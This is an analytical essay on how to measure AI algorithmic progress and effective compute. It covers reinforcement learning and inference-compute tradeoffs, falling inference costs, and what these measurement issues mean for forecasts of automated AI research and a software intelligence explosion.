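Whether scaling up reinforcement learning is efficient depends on how much of it the developer already does. In Ord's illustration, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from OpenAI's o1 to its successor o3 raises total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute. The developer gets a 2.2-fold benefit for 9% more compute, which multiplies efficiency by about 2. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, as already appeared to be true of Grok 4 in 2025 based on a chart from xAI, the next tenfold increase raises the total 5.5-fold for the same benefit. The efficiency multiplier is then about 0.4, and the developer would do better to spend the compute on pretraining, at least if there were enough text.

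These numbers are shaky. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that Ord read the slopes from a few points on charts whose compute figures OpenAI had mostly removed. It adds that OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the budget, and that a better algorithm has more than doubled the slope in published experiments. If the slope doubled, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute would be worth a 4.6-fold increase in pretraining compute. That is less than the 5.5-fold rise in total compute, so the return would still fall as reinforcement learning took up more of the budget.

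### The case for calling them efficiency gains

Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts some post-training methods in a category of algorithmic changes that "are not really quantifiable" as efficiency. In replies to the post, readers objected that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning let a much smaller model match a larger base model, so these methods save compute just as a better architecture does.

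This fits the usual definition of software progress. The definition in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* doesn't restrict the compute saving to a particular stage of training. GPT-5 is a prominent example. According to Epoch AI, it used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates the gain from reasoning training as a multiple of pretraining compute. It fitted a curve to the pretraining compute and scores of OpenAI's GPT models, then calculated that GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much compute to match o1 on a test of PhD-level science questions. Other benchmarks and pairs of models gave multiples between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10. Only around a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement,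 so reasoning training helps on a broader range of benchmarks than most of the enhancements from 2023. For one pair of Claude models, though, about half the gain came from the model thinking longer when it was used.

Byrnes replied that he wasn't dismissing these methods, but that they couldn't explain the measured halving of required compute every eight months, because that measurement used prediction loss. The other side answered that loss had become the wrong measure once developers shifted their effort to reasoning. On this point the two sides disagree more about which kind of progress needs explaining than about the facts.

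The objectors say that reinforcement learning made advanced mathematics and long programming tasks possible when these had been far out of reach for older models. This argument creates a problem for their own position because, if it is right, the gain on those tasks may have no finite value. Epoch AI similarly concedes that for very large gains, the equivalent pretraining run may be purely fictional because there isn't enough text for it.

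A comment under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares reasoning training to the Transformer, which counts as algorithmic progress. But the Transformer replaced an older architecture within the same training budget, while reinforcement learning adds a stage with its own budget. If reinforcement learning improves results as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would, and it adds 20% to total training compute, the gain per unit of training compute is a factor of about 8.3. If it doubles the total, the gain is a factor of 5.

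## What happens when models can also use more compute at inference?

If a model can use more compute at inference, its performance depends on both training compute and inference compute. The compute-equivalent gain from a new training method then depends on how much inference compute the models may use on each task. For example, a model trained with the new method might match an old one that had 30 times as much training compute when the inference budget is large, but might do worse than an old one that had the same training compute when the budget is small.

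### Reasoning, repeated attempts, search and teams

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to let a model reason for longer before it answers. Reasoning for 20,000 tokens instead of 200 uses roughly 100 times as much compute. According to Epoch AI's reading of an OpenAI chart, a 100-fold increase in inference compute raised o1's score on AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, from about 20% to about 80%.

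A model can also make many attempts at the same problem. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 1%, the chance that at least one attempt is correct is 63% with 100 attempts and 99% with 500. The correct attempt then has to be identified, which a set of tests can do for a computer program. Without such a check, a common method is majority voting, which picks the most frequent answer. This can fail however many attempts there are. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, more attempts make the wrong answer more likely to win.

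Search selects among unfinished solutions. A game-playing system such as AlphaZero examines possible moves and replies before choosing a move, and examining more positions takes more compute.

Finally, several agents can divide a task and work in parallel, though how much this helps depends on the task. Epoch AI argues that even millions of automated researchers could be limited by how well they can divide, coordinate and recombine their work. METR's *Expenditure Horizon* (2026) gives another reason why doubling spending on agents may not double the gain: if agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, a second copy will tend to find the ones the first already found.

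### Curves of equal performance

The tradeoff between training and inference can be drawn on a graph with training compute on the horizontal axis and inference compute per task on the vertical axis, both on logarithmic scales. A curve of equal performance joins all the combinations that reach the same score, such as 60%. The curve slopes down to the right because a model with more training needs less inference to reach 60%. The curve for 70% lies farther up and to the right.

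A straight diagonal means inference replaces training at a constant rate. If the curve becomes vertical at the top, extra inference has stopped helping, and a model with less training than the level where the curve turns vertical can't reach the score at any inference budget.

A better training method moves these curves to the left. The compute-equivalent gain is still the horizontal distance between old and new, but it now depends on the height at which one measures it. If P(C, I) is performance with training compute C and inference compute I, the gain G is the solution to

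P_ref(G × C, I) = P_new(C, I)

G is the same for every I only if the new method moves the curves without changing their shape.

Suppose two models are each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, one with an old method and one with a new method. Using ten times as many tokens per task adds 5 points to the old model's score and 15 to the new model's. With the old method, ten times as much training compute would add 10 points at any inference budget.

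| Tokens per task | Old model | New model | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50% | 45% | 0.32 |
| 100,000 | 55% | 60% | 3.2 |
| 1 million | 60% | 75% | 32 |

The new model's effective compute is 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the top row and 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the bottom row, a hundredfold difference for the same model. The two models perform equally well at about 32,000 tokens.

Comparing the models at different inference budgets would make the new method look even better. If the new model gets a million tokens and the old one gets 10,000, their scores differ by 25 points, which corresponds to a 316-fold gain. But the old model would have scored 10 points more with a million tokens, so a factor of ten in that gain comes from the larger budget. Comparisons between a reasoning model and an older model that answers immediately can easily contain this error.

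### Measuring the exchange rate in Hex

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the trade-off between training compute and inference compute for Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero models, ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, and saved 2,800 snapshots of them during training. The models always searched 64 positions in training, but Jones tested snapshots on a 9 × 9 board with searches of between 1 and 512 positions.

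Each tenfold increase in training compute could replace about a fifteenfold increase in search, until the search covered only a single position. Jones had expected inference compute to be much "cheaper" than training compute and was surprised that an increase in one could replace a similar increase in the other. Jones's explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to prepare the model for every position it might meet.

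Villalobos and Atkinson of Epoch AI repeated and extended this experiment in *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (2023) and found that the exchange rate between training and search depended on the level of play. At weak levels, a model with a tenth of the training compute needed about 40 times as much search to play equally well. At strong levels, a model with a fortieth of the training compute needed only about 13 times as much, so search was far more valuable there. Larger models alone could not reach perfect play, and near that level training and search could hardly replace each other, because a player needed both a well-trained model and a long search.

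Whether more training or more inference uses less total compute depends on how often the model will run. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that the compute for one inference, meaning a single pass through the model, is roughly the square root of its training compute, or about 10¹² FLOP for a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. Suppose a developer cuts that model's training compute to a tenth and makes up for it with ten times as much inference compute. This saves 9 × 10²³ FLOP once but adds 9 × 10¹² FLOP for each pass the original model would have needed. The developer therefore uses less compute in total for the first 100 billion of those passes, or 100 million answers of 1,000 tokens. A popular service would soon exceed that number, but a laboratory working on a few hard research problems might never reach it.

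### Which tasks can use more inference?

From published results on five techniques, Villalobos and Atkinson also estimated how far inference could replace training, relative to models such as GPT-4:

| Kind of task | Increase in compute per answer | Training compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks, except those that need specific facts or narrow skills | 10- to 100-fold | About 10-fold |
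| Step-by-step reasoning, or tasks that split into easier parts | 100- to 1,000-fold | About 100-fold |
| Tasks where checking is cheap and many parallel attempts cost little | 100,000- to 1,000,000-fold | 1,000- to 10,000-fold |

They had seen trades as large as those in the last row only for programming problems and formal mathematical proofs. These are rules of thumb from models that are now old, and combining techniques that work in similar ways may add little. But the pattern has held up well. The exception for specific facts makes sense, since a model that never learned a date can't work it out by reasoning for longer, although it may be able to look it up.

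Later measurements show that the benefit of extra attempts depends on whether answers can be checked. METR (2026) quotes Brown and colleagues (2024), who found that the share of problems with at least one correct attempt kept rising across four orders of magnitude in the number of attempts. Where answers couldn't be checked automatically, the results of voting and scoring models stopped improving after several hundred attempts, even though the chance that at least one attempt was correct was still rising.

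Agents show the same difference. *More compute, more capability* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested agents with a range of token budgets on several benchmarks. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25% on software engineering tasks. On AISI's own cybersecurity tasks, about 8% of the problems were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. On HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, every model's performance leveled off within its usual budget. AISI's explanation is that agents benefit most from larger budgets where they can check their work, for example by running code or testing an attack, and benefit little where feedback is weak or missing.

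### Newer models gain more from large budgets

AISI also found that newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones, as in the invented table. It measured each model's time horizon on cybersecurity tasks, in hours of human work, at 80% reliability. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon at the frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14. The larger budget also made measured progress faster, steepening the trend in time horizons by about 60% for models from the past year.

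The newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

METR found a sharper contrast on the NanoGPT speedrun, the model-training contest. It started six models from a March 2026 record of about 86 seconds and let each spend up to $10,000 over five days looking for further speedups. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR reran their solutions. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 kept improving their solutions as their spending rose into the thousands of dollars. The two largest speedups were still small, about 1% for GPT-5.5 and 1.5% for Opus 4.8.

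METR summarizes each curve by its expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. Agents tend to do better than humans below that budget and worse above it. METR estimated from interviews with two leading contestants and other evidence that each 1% speedup takes people about $2,500 of labor. That estimate gave horizons of $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5.

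These values depend heavily on the estimate of human costs. At $1,000 per 1%, the horizons fall to $120 and $160, and at $10,000 they rise to $14,400 and $9,400. The models' ranking reverses at the lowest estimate, but the $40 difference is too small to mean much. Experiments on chips also made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so the horizontal axis of these curves mostly reflects spending on experiments rather than inference compute.

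Neither AISI's results nor METR's give an exchange rate between training and inference compute like the one for Hex. Jones could vary training compute while holding the method fixed, but successive commercial models differ in training compute, data and post-training all at once. The results show that the curves of performance against inference compute have different shapes for different real models. On NanoGPT, for example, no inference budget METR tried was enough for GPT-5 to match Opus 4.8.

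### Cost at a fixed score is a different index

Many claims that AI is becoming more efficient are about the cost of running a model to reach a fixed score. This cost tracks the vertical distance between curves of equal performance, measured in money instead of FLOP, and excludes the cost of training. In the invented table, the new model reaches 60% with a tenth of the old model's tokens, so reaching that score would cost a tenth as much if both models' tokens had the same price.

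The cost of running a model can fall while the compute needed to train it rises. A developer can make a model cheaper to run by making it smaller and training it on much more text than would be best for the training budget. Villalobos and Atkinson calculated from the Chinchilla scaling law that using about 16 times as much training compute can reduce inference compute 5-fold at the same loss. The model would be cheaper to run, but its compute-equivalent gain in training would be only about one-sixteenth.

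The fastest recent estimate of falling costs comes from Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. They tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks, which fell 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question with a version of OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

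*The Price of Progress* estimates a rate of 5- to 10-fold a year before adjustments. Its best-known figure, about 3-fold a year, comes from using only open-weight models and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. It uses open-weight models because any company can run them, so competition should keep their prices close to cost.

| | Roodman and Bye | *The Price of Progress* |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in cost | 13-fold | 5- to 10-fold; about 3-fold after adjustment |
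| Benchmarks | Five, in mathematics, science and games | Three, in science, mathematics and software engineering |
| Period | Since 2023 | April 2024 to late 2025 |
| Cheaper hardware | Included | Removed from the 3-fold figure |
| Changes in profit margins | Included | Largely removed from the 3-fold figure |
| Longer or shorter answers | Included | Included |

The fair comparison is therefore between 13-fold and 5- to 10-fold. Hardware accounts for little of the gap between 13-fold and 3-fold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites a 30% yearly improvement in operations per dollar, a factor of only 1.3. The rest must come from differences in models, profit margins, benchmarks, dates and methods, and nobody has separated them. Even the 3-fold figure doesn't only reflect fewer operations, since software that uses chips more fully also lowers prices.

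The rate also depends on how recently models first reached the score. Roodman and Bye found that costs fell 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* found a similar spread, from 31-fold a year for the highest band of science scores to 1.7-fold for the lowest. Companies may charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up, and distillation can then transfer it to smaller models. A forecaster who applied the early rate for five years would greatly overestimate the fall in costs.

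Prices per token can be misleading because models use different numbers of tokens. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Zou, 2026) compared eight reasoning models on 12 kinds of task and found that in 32% of the pairs, the model with the lower list price cost more in total. Gemini 3 Flash's list price was 80% below GPT-5.4's, but it cost 38% more to run. Total cost can also fall while the price per token rises. Epoch AI reports that reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. The cost fell only about threefold, so each token must have become nearly three times as expensive.

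*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower decline, using 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. After adjusting for quality, prices per token fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. Prices per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. This doesn't contradict the 13-fold estimate, because Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that reaches a score, while Zhu's index covers the market more broadly, including models that a careful buyer would avoid. Zhu also found that leaving out benchmarks with signs of contamination (test questions that may have been in the training data) changed the index by 0.49 log points a year but barely changed the ranking of models. Any estimate that relies on benchmark scores could be similarly sensitive to contamination.

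### Fixing a standard inference budget

A natural fix is to choose a standard inference budget, such as 1 million tokens per task, and state every compute-equivalent gain at that budget. This would give a definite number and prevent comparisons in which the new model gets 100 times as many tokens as the old one.

A fixed token budget hides the most progress on long tasks. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, so a limit cuts off the longest tasks first. One of its simulated cyberattacks would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. At a standard budget of 1 million tokens, every model would fail, and the results would not show an improvement that made the attack possible with a larger budget. Larger budgets needn't be expensive, as AISI reports that runs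 with a limit of 50 million tokens cost around $10 on average.

Setting the limit so high that scores level off would avoid this problem, and METR did so in its original work on time horizons. This approach works less well now that some models keep improving at the largest budgets anyone has tested. METR also points out that agents and people may work differently if they know their budget in advance. Ryan Greenblatt similarly criticizes curves made by stopping a long run early, because an agent that knew it had only $5 to spend would probably have done better than the long run had by the time it had spent $5.

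The unit used to limit inference compute also matters. A limit in tokens favors large models, because each of their tokens takes more operations. A limit in dollars buys more compute every year as chips improve and prices fall, so some of the progress measured at "$10 per task" would not come from better training. A limit in FLOP would suit effective compute best, but outsiders can't apply it to a model whose size is secret.

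A budget could instead rise with the size of the task. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons for rising inference costs: models are completing larger tasks, and their compute may be costing more relative to human labor on the same task. Only the second suggests that developers are buying performance by spending more and more for the same work. Ord similarly asks whether the cost of agents per hour of equivalent human work is rising. A limit of, say, 10% of the human cost would allow 20 times as much spending on a 20-hour task as on a one-hour task at the same wage, which fits AISI's finding about token use.

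That limit would still give only one point on a curve. It might be right for estimating when a company would replace paid workers, but too low for a mathematical proof or a cyberattack, where someone might pay far more than the usual price of labor for a single success. AISI now tests models at several budgets for this reason. The equivalent for effective compute would be to report G at each budget, as in the invented table, where G was 0.32, 3.2 and 32.

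## What do forecasts lose if effective compute is not one quantity?

Forecasts lose the most when they describe a period in which software improves but hardware doesn't. While computing budgets are growing, they supply much of the growth in effective compute, so a wrong estimate of algorithmic progress may shift a predicted date by only a year or so. If hardware is fixed, all the growth must come from the compute-equivalent gain, and the same error can shift the date by a decade or change whether the forecast shows progress accelerating.

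### From effective compute to ability

Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (2023), written for Open Philanthropy, estimated how quickly AI could go from performing 20% of cognitive tasks to performing all of them. For each share of tasks, Davidson estimated the effective compute needed to train AI that could perform it. His best guess was that AI able to perform all tasks would need 10³⁶ FLOP using 2020 methods, and AI able to perform 20% would need a ten-thousandth of that. As the simulated AI takes on more tasks, it speeds up hardware and software research, so the next training requirement is met sooner. According to the sceptical essay *The AI explosion might never happen*, Davidson expected AI to contribute to AI research somewhat earlier than to the wider economy. His median estimate for the whole transition was about three years.

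*Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, used a simpler method. He estimated that effective compute was growing about tenfold a year, with larger training runs and better algorithms each contributing about half an order of magnitude. He compared the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which took four years, to the step from a preschooler to a smart high-school student, and expected a similar jump by 2027. He thought this could produce AI capable of doing an AI researcher's job, and that vast numbers of copies might then fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year. He counted the gains from tools and reasoning separately because they were hard to put on the same scale.

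The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has since built a more detailed model. It uses effective compute to predict how much coding AI can automate and how well AI chooses experiments, a skill the project calls research taste. The coding prediction is tied to METR's time horizon. In the model, both abilities speed up software research, which raises effective compute further.

Each of these forecasts has a step that converts effective compute into ability. Davidson uses a list of training requirements, Aschenbrenner assumes that multiplying effective compute by the same factor brings a similar jump in ability each time, and the AI Futures Project uses curves for coding and research taste. The conversion is the same whatever the source of the effective compute. On the AI Futures Project's curves, for example, a hundredfold rise from larger training runs improves coding and research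 taste exactly as much as a hundredfold rise from better data.

Suppose AI needs 1,000 times today's effective compute to do a certain job. A forecaster measures a 3-fold yearly gain from better methods, averaged over many benchmarks, but the gain on the skills this job needs is only 1.5-fold.

| Yearly gain from better methods | Years to the goal if training compute grows 4-fold a year | Years to the goal if training compute stays fixed |
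|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.8 | 6.3 |
| 1.5-fold | 3.9 | 17 |

The forecast is wrong by about a year if compute keeps growing and by almost eleven if it stops.

### Returns to software research

Whether AI could keep accelerating on fixed hardware depends, in many models, on a number called r:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

Both rates are logarithmic, so r is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research to date doubles. The faster good ideas run out, the lower r is.

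The threshold is 1 because above it, the number of researchers grows faster than the work needed for each doubling of cumulative research. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling of cumulative research takes twice as much work as the one before, but the number of researchers has grown by a factor of 2^r, so the time per doubling changes by a factor of 2^(1 − r).

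If the first doubling takes 12 months and r is 1.5, the next three take about 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months. Infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months, which is a software intelligence explosion. If r is 0.7, the next three take about 15, 18 and 22 months, and progress slows down. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes 12 months.

Software can't improve without limit, so the size of an explosion also depends on how much further software can improve. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) combined r with the initial speedup from automating research and the distance to the fundamental limits of efficient computation. It estimated a 60% chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year.

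The argument assumes that greater efficiency lets a company run more AI researchers. But most estimates of r use the fall in training compute needed to reach a given capability, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on inference compute. A method that reduces only training compute doesn't let the company run more researchers, though it might use the compute it saves to train a better model.

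The value of r also depends heavily on the estimate of algorithmic progress. Tadepalli puts the growth in research staff at leading laboratories at about 2.4-fold a year, so r is above 1 only if efficiency improves faster than that. r would be 0.55 at Gundlach's speedrun rate of 1.6-fold, 1.15 at Ho and colleagues' 2.7-fold, and 2.1 at the 6-fold rate from benchmark scores. Counting the compute for experiments as a research input raises the threshold to about 3.2-fold a year, so the 2.7-fold estimate would then give an r below 1.

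Published estimates also fall on both sides of the threshold. Tadepalli lists central values from 0.83, for computer chess, to 1.89, for language models. The higher figure comes from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They argue that new experiments are the best way to make progress on a question on which experts disagree widely.

### Does growing compute inflate r?

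Historical estimates of r come from years when training runs were growing quickly. If an algorithm's gain increases with scale, some of the measured gain comes from the extra compute, which wouldn't be available during an explosion on fixed hardware.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the problem with made-up numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It measures a year of algorithmic progress by comparing the 2026 model with the scaling curve for the company's 2025 methods. To find the gain available on fixed hardware, it should instead train a model with its 2026 methods and 10²⁵ FLOP, then compare that model with the same curve.

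| What the company compares with its 2025 methods | Compute used | Compute the 2025 methods would need | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2026 model | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | About 3-fold |
| The 2026 methods with the 2025 budget | 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.5-fold |

Davidson concludes that the bias is real but small, because he thinks AI companies measure their progress every few months against their own recent methods. Compute has little time to grow between measurements, and with a recent baseline, a company wouldn't keep counting the Transformer's widening lead over older designs as new progress.

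In his example, the gain rises by a third as the training budget triples. By Gundlach and colleagues' exponents, the Transformer's gain over the LSTM would rise by about half. Most later refinements appear to depend on scale much less than the Transformer's gain does, so the true bias in a year-to-year comparison could be smaller than in the example.

A small bias can still matter when r is close to 1. Lowering growth from 3.3-fold (the unrounded figure) to 2.5-fold removes about a quarter of it on a logarithmic scale, so an r of 1.2 would become 0.9. With these invented numbers, the correction would change the forecast from an explosion to a slowdown.

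The bias is much larger in long historical comparisons. Gundlach and colleagues project a 21,400-fold efficiency gain between 2017 and 2025. Forethought estimates that the gain would have been only 155-fold if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency would then have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, which would cut an estimate of r roughly in half. Almost all of the remaining gain comes from the switch to the Transformer. The 13-month figure would be different for training runs of another size.

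Both arguments can be right because they are about different data. Davidson's argument is about measurements made inside AI companies, which outsiders can't see and which he asks the companies to publish. Public estimates for language models use long series that span the arrival of the Transformer, so the bias Forethought describes is more likely to affect them.

Fixed hardware could also slow the discovery of new algorithms, and no correction to past gains would capture that effect. In a guest post for Epoch AI, Henry Josephson argues that a software intelligence explosion is less likely than it seems because the most valuable advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and test. According to Josephson, Davidson replies that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though a smaller share of the world's experiments are near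 the frontier in size. Josephson answers that "small" experiments at a leading laboratory now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, far more than researchers had a few years ago.

The Chinese company DeepSeek provides evidence for both. It trained DeepSeek-V3 with 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for its largest Llama 3.1 model. Limited hardware evidently didn't prevent large efficiency gains. But according to Josephson, the techniques that helped DeepSeek most work best at large scale.

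Scale dependence could even make an explosion more likely, if the explosion happens late enough. Forethought suggests that each increase in compute may open up a new set of algorithms. If an explosion began when training runs had reached 10³² FLOP, many algorithms that don't work at 10²⁷ might be available. This is speculative, but it weakens any forecast that applies the past decade's returns to a future decade.

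### Separating capability from efficiency

The usual models measure research as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli points out that, in these models, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He finds this implausible, and in October 2026 he proposed a model with two quantities.

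*Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. *Efficiency* is the research output AI produces per unit of inference compute on those tasks. (Tadepalli calls inference compute multiplied by efficiency "effective compute", which is different from the training measure used elsewhere.) Research requires many kinds of task, and doing more of one can only partly make up for doing less of another.

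Suppose efficiency improves but capability doesn't. The automated tasks become almost free, and progress then depends on people doing the rest. Even with unlimited AI labor, research can't exceed

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

where L is the amount of human labor, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ describes how easily one task can substitute for another. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61 for σ, automating half the tasks can raise research output at most 6-fold, however cheap AI becomes. Automating 90% raises the limit to about 370-fold.

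Capability gains alone also can't increase research capacity indefinitely. If a company has 100 human researchers and its chips can do the work of 1,000 more, its total research capacity is at most 1,100 researchers. Automating more kinds of task only divides the same 1,000 among more tasks. Efficiency gains raise the limit by letting the same chips do the work of more researchers, so they act like population growth among AI researchers.

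An explosion requires both kinds of progress to outpace the growing difficulty of research, so there are two versions of r, and both must exceed 1. The efficiency version is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs, which is 0.92/0.86 = 1.07. Reducing it by about 6% would bring it to 1.

The capability version takes more steps because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every task that would take a person no longer than the model's time horizon, and no task that would take longer. He estimates from METR's data that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of its growth to software. He divides the resulting rate by the growth in research inputs, adjusting for how easily tasks substitute for one another,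 and gets about 3.5.

Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from ranges supported by published evidence. Both versions exceeded 1 in 49% of them, only the capability version in 37%, only the efficiency version in 7%, and neither in 7%. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the distributions he chose and the data come from a period when compute was growing.

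Separating the two quantities changed the result. The efficiency condition held in 56% of the simulations and the capability condition in 85%, so checking only one would have made an explosion look more likely than checking both. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of cases. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

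Using two quantities is better than using one, but each still combines things that may need to be measured separately. Ranking tasks by length treats capability as a single scale, though a model may finish a long programming task and fail at a short one that requires judgment. The estimate of how much work each doubling automates rests on just 15 tasks longer than four hours. Within each task, a better answer and a cheaper answer also count as the same kind of improvement, so the problem of the first-year students recurs on a smaller scale.

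The model also leaves out compute for experiments, which could be one of the main obstacles to an explosion. Two other simplifications could bias it against an explosion. It excludes full automation of research, and it counts superhuman research taste, a skill the AI Futures Project's forecasts depend on heavily, only as extra efficiency.

### What a capability index could show about Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest look so far at whether the feedback loop has begun. Over eleven weeks, a small team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff and AI use. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers.

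METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised by a speedup near 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The main evidence was that scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

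Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores gave estimates from 1.1, which means Anthropic had barely sped up, to 2.9, which means it had made almost three years of progress in one year. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

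The choice of models matters even within Anthropic. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart for particular groups of models and suggested that the data fit a one-time jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one. The choice of tasks probably matters too. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index, the AECI, gives more weight to coding and work by agents, while Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics at the top of the scale. The emphasis on coding may make the AECI more useful for forecasting automated AI research, but it makes it a worse measure of general progress.

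We can't tell from a steeper index alone how much faster effective compute is growing, because that depends on how many points represent a tenfold rise. dprkay puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before that. If ten points represent a tenfold rise, yearly growth in effective compute went from about 34-fold to 800-fold. If twenty points do, it went from about 6-fold to 28-fold. METR's ratio of 1.9 is the same in both cases, but a forecast that starts from effective compute would differ greatly between them.

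METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current speedup, although other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025.

A rival explanation, from nostalgebraist, is that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, when they adopted large-scale reasoning training. Nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's speedup in 2024, because the agents weren't yet good enough. An index can't show which explanation is right, because more AI labor and a better training method would both make it rise faster. But the forecasts differ, because a feedback loop should keep strengthening, while a switch to a new method would give a steeper line that then stays straight.

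In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson separates the loop into three links: better models supply more research labor, more labor produces more total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He thinks METR's findings make the first link look much stronger than he had believed. The findings are less informative about whether labor alone can drive research. Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute, which is evidence against the view that extra labor barely helps unless compute growth also speeds up. But compute might still cap the speedup at several times today's pace. And because training runs kept growing, Anthropic's experience can't show what would happen to scale-dependent algorithms if that growth stopped.

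Davidson now expects full automation of AI research considerably sooner than he used to. He also thinks an intelligence explosion is somewhat more likely, though he says it could still go either way. He is less confident that it will happen than the AI Futures Project seems to be.

### Which forecasts survive

Forecasts that directly extend a trend in the ability they predict lose the least, because they don't convert anything into compute. If the length of software tasks that models can finish has doubled every few months, a forecaster can project the next year or two without knowing how much of the growth came from chips, data or reinforcement learning. The projection covers only tasks like those in the test, and it could fail if one of the causes of growth stopped.

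The forecast that AI will speed up AI research also still stands, since it doesn't need r to be above 1. With an r of 0.7, automation could still greatly increase research labor and bring several years of unusually fast progress before diminishing returns took over. Davidson makes the same point about automation without an explosion. Using a measure with several parts changes the forecast of how long the fast period lasts and which skills improve during it.

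If effective compute is not one quantity, forecasts of when AI will be able to do specific jobs are less reliable than forecasts of general progress. Aschenbrenner's figure of tenfold yearly growth summarized the trend reasonably well and supported the broad expectation that models would become much more capable by 2027. It doesn't follow that a given number of orders of magnitude produces an AI researcher. If the gains go mainly to skills that computers can grade, a model could reach the predicted effective compute and excel at programming, yet still choose experiments badly. Davidson's 2023 forecast has a similar weakness. It measures the gap between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do all of them as a ten-thousandfold increase in effective compute, but the last tasks may need a kind of improvement that more effective compute doesn't bring.

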